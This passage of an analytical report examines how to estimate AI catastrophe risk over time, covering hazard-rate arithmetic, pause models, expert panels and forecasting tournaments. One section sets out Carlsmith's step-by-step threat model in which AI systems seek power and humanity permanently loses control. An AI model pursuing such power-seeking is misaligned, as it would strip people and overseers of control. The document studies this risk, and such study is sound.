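Loan risk estimates are a good model for reporting AI risk, since different decisions about a chatbot also need different estimates. In banking, and for hurricane models in Florida, outside rules determine which estimate a company must use for each purpose. An AI developer that assesses itself under a voluntary policy can choose whichever assumption gives the more convenient answer.

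More Atlantic storms do not always mean more US landfalls, and something similar is probably true of AI, where a rise in jailbreaks or minor violations need not mean that a catastrophe has become more likely. RMS had decades of data on the share of major hurricanes that reached the coast, but that share varied too much to be reliable. Nobody has comparable data on the share of jailbreaks that lead to mass death.

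The comparison is weakest where it depends on repeated events. In *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat called the US record sparse, although it contained about 180 landfalls since 1900. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and nobody could collect a second data point after an irreversible loss of control.

The other fields also have cycles that analysts partly understand. Recessions end, El Niño comes and goes, and stress on a fault builds up again after each earthquake. A safeguard that fails and gets repaired has a similar cycle, so a long-run average of its downtime can make sense. The abilities of AI models have no such cycle, because developers keep replacing their models with stronger ones. An average over past models could therefore be too low for every future year, whereas the long-run hurricane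 average was too low only in active phases.

Attackers can also respond to safeguards, for example by waiting for a filter to fail, whereas a storm's path does not depend on the insurer's model. Credit risk is the most similar of the three to AI risk in this respect, because banks that expect more defaults may lend less and so cause some of them.

Pielke advised people making decisions about hurricanes to start from the historical record and label any departure from it as a hedge, so that others could see how much came from data and how much from judgement. An AI assessor can follow this advice for filter outages and break-ins, but an estimate for catastrophes would be almost entirely a hedge in Pielke's sense.

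## Estimating risk that changes over years and decades

An assessor who estimates risk decades ahead has to forecast how the hazard will change. Assuming it will stay at today's level is easier, but the error grows the further ahead the estimate goes.

Suppose that the hazard of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today. If it stays there for ten years, the cumulative hazard is 0.01 and the probability of catastrophe is 1.0%. If it doubles every two years, the hazard after t years is 0.1% × 2^(t/2), and the area under that curve over ten years is

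H = 0.1% × (2^5 − 1) / (½ ln 2) = 0.089

This gives a probability of 8.6%. An assessor who estimated today's hazard correctly but assumed it would stay constant would understate the decade's risk more than eightfold. Over half of the risk falls in the last two years, when the hazard rises from 1.6% to 3.2% a year.

The hazard's growth rate can matter more than its initial level. Doubling the initial hazard to 0.2% raises the ten-year probability to 16%, while halving the doubling time to one year raises it to 77%. A doubling time of four years lowers it to 2.7%. Better data on today's hazard would do little to narrow that range.

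Over longer periods, the estimate also depends on how the hazard changes after its initial rise. In every row of the table except the first, the hazard doubles every two years for the first ten years.

| Hazard after year ten | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 20 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout, with no rise | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Drops at once to 0.1% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 12% |
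| Halves every two years | 8.6% | 16% | 17% |
| Stays at 3.2% | 8.6% | 34% | 75% |
| Keeps doubling | 8.6% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If the hazard later falls, cumulative risk grows more slowly but doesn't shrink, so a gradual fall adds about as much risk as the rise did. Someone who expects the danger to pass therefore has to say when the hazard will start to fall and how fast.

### A constant hazard of unknown size

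An assessor may instead think that the hazard is constant without knowing how high it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year. The mean is 5.05%, and using that for fifty years gives H = 2.5 and a probability of 92%. Averaging the two outcomes gives a very different answer:

½ × (1 − e^(−0.05)) + ½ × (1 − e^(−5)) = ½ × 4.9% + ½ × 99.3% = 52%

The 52% is correct. If the hazard is 10%, the catastrophe will almost certainly happen well before year fifty, so the hazard in the remaining years adds almost nothing to the total risk. If the hazard is 0.1%, the world will probably avoid catastrophe. Using the mean hazard overstates the risk because it applies some of the high case's excess hazard to the low case. The survival probability, e^(−H), is convex in the cumulative hazard H, so the average of the two survival probabilities is higher than the survival probability at the average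 hazard.

Using the mean would be nearly right if one of the two hazards were picked at random each year, which would give 91%. This is why averaging worked for the safeguard that fails and recovers many times a year. It doesn't work when the hazard depends on a fact that stays the same throughout the horizon, such as whether a method of training AI is basically safe. Over a single year the difference is small, since the two calculations give 4.9% and 4.8%.

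Every year without a catastrophe is also evidence for the lower of the two hazards. To apply Bayes' rule, the assessor multiplies each hazard's initial 50% probability by the chance of having had no catastrophe so far under that hazard, then rescales the two results to add up to 100%.

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance that the hazard is 10% | Expected hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.1% |
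| 1 | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.17% |

The expected hazard falls about thirtyfold in fifty years even though the true hazard never changes. The same effect makes it risky to convert a long-range forecast into an annual rate. A probability of 52% over fifty years is 1.5% a year if spread evenly, which is less than a third of the expected hazard for the first year. A company that based its current decisions on this rate would not be cautious enough.

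### Why a forecast is not a coin flip

The forum post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* criticizes the common practice of extrapolating a yearly forecast as if it were the known odds of a coin. For example, experts had put the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year, and an article and a tweet turned this into more than 50% over a century. Someone certain that a coin is fair would still expect heads half the time after a million heads in a row, but a forecaster who said 1% would presumably lower the figure after fifty peaceful years.

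The post illustrates the difference with a deliberately high 5% annual chance of war. If that rate is fixed, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6%. If the forecaster starts at 5% but lowers the estimate after each peaceful year, the chance is 17%. With more realistic inputs, this updating reduces the chance of war within a century from 76% to 57%.

The gamma prior, which the estimates from short records used, shows how this works. A prior worth α events in β years gives a chance of no event in the next T years of

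(β / (β + T))^α

A prior equivalent to one war in 20 years has a mean of 5% a year. It gives a 20/120, or 17%, chance of a peaceful century, which matches the figure in the post. After 40 peaceful years, the expected rate drops from 5% to 1/60, or 1.7%, a year.

How much the forecaster learns depends on how firmly the evidence supports the starting figure. If the estimate is 1% a year, the chance of war within a century is 21% when the evidence is worth ten years of data, 50% when it is worth a hundred years, and 61% when it is worth a thousand. A fixed rate of 1% a year gives 63%. One rule of thumb from the discussion below the post is to be wary when the evidence covers no more time than the forecast. This caution applies to any forecast of AI risk for the coming century.

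The discussion also includes a warning that this kind of learning assumes the risk doesn't change over time. Suppose the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% now and is equally likely to stay there or to double every two years. The ten-year risk is then 4.8%, the average of 1.0% if the annual risk stays constant and 8.6% if it keeps doubling. Four years without a catastrophe would lower the chance that the risk is doubling only from 50% to 49.9%, and ten years would lower it to 48%. The two cases are too similar early on to tell apart from survival alone. An assessor worried about a growing danger needs other evidence, such as tests of what new models can do.

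### Hazard from having a capability and from advancing it

State hazard builds up with time, while step hazard builds up with progress. Gan, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

A slower pace of AI development adds state hazard before a given generation of models is reached, but reduces step hazard over a given period. Suppose that each new generation brings a step hazard of 1% and that operating the models brings a state hazard of 0.5% a year. At one generation a year, reaching the sixth takes six years, with a cumulative hazard of 6% + 3% = 9%. At one generation every two years, it takes twelve years, with a cumulative hazard of 6% + 6% = 12%. Over the next six years, however, the slower pace produces only three generations, so the cumulative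 hazard is 3% + 3% = 6% instead of 9%.

If developers learn nothing about safety in the extra time, slowing down therefore raises the risk before a given capability milestone and lowers the risk before a given date. Two people can disagree about whether a slowdown is dangerous simply because one is thinking of a date and the other of a milestone. A single annual rate for step hazard also makes little sense unless the assessor states the assumed pace of progress.

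### A model of an 18-month takeoff

Gan's model of the takeoff period puts these elements together. The hazard per month is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, v is the pace at which capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of ln 2, or 0.69, in S halves the hazard. State and step hazard both rise steeply with capability before safety knowledge reduces them.

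Gan took the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed as an input from the AI Futures Project's worked example. That probability corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or 1.386, so Gan scaled the hazards to add up to this total and assumed that state and step hazard contribute equally. Each contributes ln 2, so either alone would give a 50% chance of catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe from both is 25%.

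The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the 18 months to 1.20 a month at the end. At a constant rate of 1.20, the chance of a catastrophe within one month would be about 70%. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in roughly the last three months, because Gan assumed that the hazard rises steeply with capability and that capability rises fastest at the end.

An assessor who measured the total hazard perfectly on the first day and assumed it stayed constant for 18 months would report a risk of 8% instead of 75%. A strict current-state estimate, which also leaves out step hazard, would give about 4%. Both figures would accurately describe the first day.

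A limit on the monthly hazard does not guarantee a low total risk either. Gan considers a ceiling of 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and allows development to take up to 30 months. If the industry stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. In his simulation of a policy that puts safety research first, the total risk is 2% to 8%, because the hazard stays below the ceiling for most of the period.

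### What a pause does in the model

During a pause, step hazard stops while state hazard continues. Gan's basic case is a pause of 12 months at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual rate. Each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year's research leaves 35.6% of it. Waiting adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. The total is

H = 0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.51

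and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

The AI Futures Project had judged that the risk would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represented that policy as a year's pause and set the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, so the figure is not evidence that a pause works. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

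The model is more informative about timing, given its assumptions. The value of a short pause, in cumulative hazard saved per month, is

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of waiting. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It shrinks as the takeoff proceeds, because waiting with a stronger model is more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the risk.

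A later pause is sometimes better than an early one. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to start a one-year pause is month 9.2. Either assumption alone makes little or no difference to the best date. Assessors therefore need to know whether lessons from today's models will apply to later ones, which they cannot learn from the safety record of today's models.

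In the model, a year's pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Companies keep adding computing power during the pause, so they later pass through the most dangerous levels of capability faster and spend less time exposed to state hazard. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If a sudden catch-up is more dangerous than that, even an early pause could raise the risk.

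A forecast that relies on a pause also has to allow for the pause ending early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two countries. A country that secretly broke the agreement would need 12 months to reach the frontier at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later, because computing power keeps growing. In the paper's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, and a forecast that assumed five full years of safety research would leave out the chance that the agreement collapses.

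### How much depends on the borrowed figure

Gan says his scenario shows what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, and he notes that other forecasts and expert surveys give much lower risks. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, he treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25%. A 25% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.29, about a fifth of the ln 4 that corresponds to 75%.

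Some conclusions depend less than others on which assumptions are used. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. The reductions are 24 and 11 percentage points, but the cumulative hazard falls by nearly half in both cases. An assessor who rejects the 75% estimate can still use this proportional reduction in hazard if the assumed productivity of safety research is plausible.

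Counting hazard only during the takeoff matters more when the estimated risk is 25% than when it is 75%. A later hazard of 1% a year for fifty years, which raised the 75% estimate to 85%, would more than double the 25% estimate, to 55%. Including this later hazard would also change the best policy. If the danger is about to end, safety knowledge gained during a pause late in the takeoff has little hazard left to reduce, but if the danger continues, that knowledge protects people for decades.

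### Is the danger temporary?

Gan's assumption is an unusually short version of an older idea. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the stage when a civilisation has invented technologies that could destroy it and must either learn to limit them or perish. The philosopher Toby Ord, among others, thinks humanity is in such a period. He estimates a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2100.

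Ord's figure is for one particular century, not every century. Most of it comes from AI, and a comment on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* objects to extrapolating it because AI is a step risk. The risk should fall after the transition to very advanced AI if that transition is the main danger, but it could last as long as the technology does if the main danger is living alongside such AI, with many people able to misuse it.

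Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the case for a temporary danger is weak and that much depends on it. He is a philosopher, and his target is the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because it protects an enormous future. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and each century has the same value. The expected length of the future is then

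(1 − r) / r centuries

which is four centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 at a risk of 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. At the higher risk there is more danger to remove, but the future that it protects is shorter by the same proportion. People who think the risk is very high therefore have less reason than they suppose to expect a vast future, unless the risk will soon fall.

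The next table applies his time-of-perils formula, using a risk of 20% a century during the perilous period and 0.1% afterwards.

| Length of the perilous period | Expected future, in centuries | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 800 | 20 |
| Five centuries | 330 | 8 |
| Fifty centuries | 4 | 0.1 |
| Permanent | 4 | 0.1 |

The end of a dangerous period matters only if the period is short enough for humanity to have a reasonable chance of surviving it. *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, describes the hypothesis as fewer than fifty centuries of raised risk followed by a risk of less than 1% a century. Even fifty centuries may be too long, because at a risk of 20% a century humanity would have about a one-in-70,000 chance of surviving them. Thorstad also considers what happens if each century is more valuable than the last,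 or if one action reduces the risk in every future century. At a risk of 20% a century, neither change makes the value of reducing risk astronomical on the assumptions he thinks plausible.

A defender of the time of perils can reply that a permanently high risk is just as hard to believe. At 20% a century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about one in five billion, and humans have existed for much longer than that. The risk must therefore have risen fairly recently, and the claim that it will never fall also needs an argument. But one past rise does not show that a fall is coming, because each new technology could bring a new danger as people learn to manage the last one. Whether the risk falls depends on which technologies are still to come and whether any of them would make the world much safer.

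Uncertainty about the risk can't replace the time of perils in the case for astronomical value, even though it makes the expected future much longer. If the risk is constant but equally likely to be 0.1% or 39.9% a century, its mean is 20%, yet the expected future is about 500 centuries, compared with four if the risk were known to be 20%. Every century that humanity survived would also make the lower figure more likely. But almost all of that expected future comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.1%, which leaves little danger to remove. Most of the danger that anyone could remove comes from the possibility that the risk is 39.9%, in which case the future is probably short anyway. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth therefore still adds only a tenth of a century to the expected future.

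Whether the risk is permanent or temporary matters less for most estimates of AI risk than the stakes of the dispute suggest. If the risk this century is 20%, the chance of catastrophe by the end of the century is 20% on either view. Over ten centuries, it is 89% if the risk is permanent and 21% if it drops to 0.1% per century after the first. An assessor deciding whether to release a model can ignore the later centuries, but must still ask whether the danger from AI will last for months or decades. Thorstad's conclusion is about the value of reducing the risk, and gives no reason to think the risk is low. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) quotes him as saying that existential threats still deserve to be taken seriously.

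### Multiplying steps instead of adding up years

An assessor can also estimate a long-run risk without an annual rate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The last column of the table shows his overall estimate divided by the probabilities of the steps that have already happened.

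| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Risk of catastrophe once this step has happened |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 9.9% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% |
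| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. The risk from this route is negligible until someone builds such systems, and it jumps each time another step happens. An incident that caused $1 trillion of damage in the way Carlsmith describes would raise it to 38%. A year without a catastrophe is mildly reassuring. A constant hazard of about 0.11% a year over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 would give the same 5.1% total, and is close to the 0.1% in the first example of a frozen hazard, but it would misrepresent the estimate by leaving out these changes.

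Unlike an estimate that holds the hazard fixed, the steps also allow for people to react. Carlsmith put the fourth step at 65% rather than higher partly because he expected a good number of warnings before any failure on that scale. He thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond, but doubted that all of them would. His estimate for the fifth step also allows for recovery after very costly failures.

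When many judgements are multiplied together, small errors in the same direction compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps raises the final estimate from 5% to 12%. When he used low and high figures for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

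The method has biases of its own. People may give later steps probabilities that are too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They may also be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, in which case adding steps lowers the result. To check for this, Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This check is weak because he already knew the answer from the longer version. Catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so he suggested adding a percentage point or two. That adjustment does not cover the chance that the whole model is wrong.

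Part of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the 75% in Gan's scenario exists because the 5% accounts for the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. Assuming companies can build them and have strong reasons to, Carlsmith's figure is 9.9%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from different views about how hard it is to make AI safe and how well people would correct failures, and changing the time horizon would not remove it.

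The two methods can also be combined, using steps to estimate whether a danger begins and a hazard rate to estimate the risk after that. For example, Carlsmith's 65% chance that such systems become possible by 2070 can be combined with an invented hazard of 1% a year from then on. If the arrival date is equally likely to be any time between 2021 and 2070, the risk by 2070 is 14%. If the systems would arrive in 2030 or not at all, the risk is 21%. The second figure is higher only because people would, on average, live with the danger for longer before 2070.

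## Asking experts about present and future conditions

Carlsmith's 5% estimate was one person's judgement, and he said it changed with his mood. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking several people. Researchers can combine the answers only if the experts all had the same conditions in mind, so the wording of the question matters as much as the choice of experts.

### How a panel works

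The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. An assessor would take these steps:

1. Choose experts who know different parts of the problem. For a biological attack that uses a chatbot, the panel needs people who understand the safeguards, the biology and the attackers.
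2. State the harm, the dates and everything that the experts should treat as fixed.
3. Collect estimates and written reasons privately, so that nobody follows the most senior person in the room.
4. Share the estimates and reasons without names.
5. Let the experts revise their answers.
6. Combine the revised answers by a rule chosen in advance.

A variant called the IDEA protocol adds a live discussion between the two rounds. Experts also give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Thinking about the extremes is meant to reduce experts' tendency to be overconfident.

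The method used to combine experts' answers can change the result a great deal. If five experts give 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is 4.5%. Most of the mean comes from the expert who said 20%, but the median would be the same if that expert had given any other answer above 0.5%.

Analysts can also give better forecasters more weight. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts also answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as the experts claimed. If one expert says 1% and another says 9%, equal weights give 5%, but a weight of 80% on the first gives 2.6%. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risk. Someone who knows how often today's filters fail may have no special insight into 2050, so a panel that answers questions about both would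 need a separate test for each.

Panels are also slow. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts multiple years. Anthropic replaces its main model so often that a panel starting a current-state estimate when one model is released might not finish before the next replaces it.

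### Three versions of one question

Suppose an assessor wants the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036. The question could take any of these forms:

- **Conditions frozen.** "Assume that the AI models, safeguards, users and threats of January 1, 2027, stay the same for the whole ten years. What is the probability?"
- **Present trends continuing.** "Assume that AI capabilities, use and safeguards keep improving or spreading at their average pace since 2024, and that no government or company adopts major new restrictions. What is the probability?"
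- **All things considered.** "Allow for everything you think might happen, including faster or slower progress, new laws, pauses and responses to accidents. What is the probability?"

An expert might answer 0.5%, 8% and 4%. The gap between the first two answers is the danger this expert expects from continued progress. The last answer is lower than the second because the expert thinks progress may slow or people will respond. Another expert who expects progress to speed up could reasonably make the last answer the highest of the three.

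Asking all three questions also exposes inconsistencies. If the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that present trends will continue, those futures alone contribute 4 percentage points to the overall risk. An overall answer of 4% then implies that every other future carries no risk, which the expert probably doesn't believe.

Surveys usually ask only for an overall probability, so readers have to guess what assumptions it includes. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, and the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%. One of his readers pointed out that some of the optimists may be assuming that governments will ban or curb the technology. A low estimate based on that assumption would not be an argument against regulation.

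### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to elicit these probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at forecasting events in the near future. They made forecasts alone, debated them in teams and revised them. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions about the next few years. For later dates, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, because forecasts for years as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes.

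Hadshar, writing with FRI, gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
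| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

These were all-things-considered questions. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement, but the two groups did not converge in most categories of risk, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. People who were better at predicting the other participants' answers tended to give lower risk estimates. They may have been better forecasters, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

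A follow-up survey asked many of the participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even with this assumption, the superforecasters' median was half of the experts' median without it. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about how dangerous such AI would be, and less about when it would arrive.

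The two groups also seem to have disagreed about how long the danger would last. When the horizon was extended to 2200, the superforecasters' median rose to 3% and the experts' to 7%. So two thirds of the superforecasters' risk came after 2100, compared with one seventh of the experts'.

### Turning the medians into yearly rates

The cumulative hazard between two dates is the difference between their values of −ln(1 − P). For the experts between the end of 2030 and the end of 2050, it is

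−ln(0.95) + ln(0.9965) = 0.0513 − 0.0035 = 0.0478

Over twenty years, that is 0.24% a year. The same calculation gives these rates for the other periods, counting from the end of October 2022.

| Group | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

Neither group's answers fit a constant hazard rate. Applying the experts' rate up to 2030 to the rest of the century would give a risk of 3.3% by 2100, but the experts' own estimate was 12%. For the superforecasters, the same calculation would give 0.1%, compared with their estimate of 2.13%.

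These rates are only rough, because the median for each date may come from a different person. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% for 2050 and 20% for 2100, a second gives 5% and 6%, and a third gives 10% and 12%. The medians are 5% and 12%, as in the tournament, and imply a hazard of 0.15% a year after 2050. None of the three forecasters believes that rate, because their own answers imply hazards of 0.43%, 0.02% and 0.04% a year.

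The decline after 2050 is also ambiguous. The experts may have expected AI to become safer, or they may have thought the hazard was constant but been unsure how high it was, in which case their expected hazard would fall with each year survived. A twenty-year average also doesn't show any short peak in the hazard. Only 30 AI experts answered, and if their median for 2050 had been 6% instead of 5%, the rate for 2031–2050 would have been 0.29%.

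In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy used the same tournament to estimate yearly rates for pandemics. He wanted to know whether faster science would do more harm than good by helping people engineer viruses. The table gives his rates for a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity.

| Type of pandemic and group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | After 2050 |
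|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Natural, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Clancy interprets the rise and fall in the experts' rates for engineered pandemics as a biological "time of perils", but calls the evidence weak. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, and most of the changes were much smaller than the disagreement among experts. The rate for natural pandemics, which new technology should affect less, also rose by half and then fell. This suggests that part of the pattern for engineered pandemics has little to do with engineering.

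### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can score the tournament's forecasts for 2050 yet, but 38 of its shorter-term questions had been settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI models reached on three standard tests. Experts had given 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3% for a mathematics test, 25% and 7.2% for a test of general knowledge, and 43.5% and 20.1% for a reading test. The same thing has happened more recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,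 scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

This is a reason to distrust answers that assume slow progress, but it does not show that the risk forecasts were too low. A forecaster who misjudges how soon powerful AI will arrive can still be right about how dangerous it is. In the superforecasters' answers about AGI, the median for extinction rose more than fourfold, but only to 1%, which gives a rough idea of how much correcting the assumption of slow progress could matter.

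FRI has since asked a new panel of experts how likely an AI catastrophe is. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their estimate as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. According to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, FRI asked the question in late spring 2026 and defined a catastrophe as the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population.

The new panel's figure for 2030 is almost the same as the 0.35% from 2022, but it covers only about four and a half years instead of more than eight. The new answers therefore imply a higher hazard than the 2022 answers up to the end of 2030 (about 0.07% a year instead of 0.04%) and a much lower one over the following twenty years (0.09% a year instead of 0.24%), which is closer to a constant hazard. The two panels were made up of different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed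 their mind.

An individual's estimate can be far from any panel's. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. That averages more than 1% a year, which is at least fifteen times the new panel's annual rate up to 2030, and it is for a worse outcome than the panel considered.

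In September 2026 FRI also began to publish forecasts made by AI models. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a group of leading models that search for evidence and update their probabilities every week. Harford reports that their forecasts give a less than 0.5% chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. The models also forecast smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, and people can check those forecasts sooner. Harford thinks the smaller forecasts might help us understand the larger risks, though a good record of forecasting accidents would be limited evidence about a different kind of catastrophe.

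The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. This is close to asking separately about frozen conditions and present trends, but the models may be less reliable on conditional questions like these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones in an earlier FRI test.

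### Asking about a level of capability

An assessor can also avoid dates altogether and ask how dangerous AI would be if it could do a particular task. The research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators did this for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they calculated the expected yearly damage as

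number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team began with a baseline in which attackers got no significant help from AI, using police, government and industry data that mostly covered the previous two or three years. Outside specialists reviewed the figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of this review, in which the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave to one specialist. He objected to all three.

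Next, the team linked the baseline to AI capability using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty, chose about five from each benchmark, and asked experts to imagine an AI that could reliably do everything up to a given task but usually failed at anything harder. The experts then estimated each part of the formula for attackers with full access to that AI. Finally, a computer drew thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the total damage.

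The team approached 43 human experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as people with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

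In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some extreme losses and lowered the average. An AI that could do every task in both benchmarks raised the expected damage substantially further. The team calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

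These models represent present capability with a "state of the art" setting, which corresponds to the best benchmark scores available in October 2025. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI agent found 12.5% of the vulnerabilities in BountyBench. Developers have released stronger models since then, so an assessor should not use that setting to estimate today's risk. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access, with no working safeguards, and the baseline reflects the defences of a few years ago.

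The relationship between capability and damage may stay useful for longer, because an assessor can use it to update the damage estimate as AI improves. Suppose experts judge that a certain attack would cause $150 million of damage a year with today's AI and $400 million with an AI that had mastered the benchmarks. A current-state estimate for next year is $150 million. If the assessor expects the stronger AI to arrive halfway through the year, the estimate becomes $275 million. The experts' judgement of the damage is separate from the forecast of when the AI will arrive, so someone who disagrees with one can keep the other.

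### Language models as panelists

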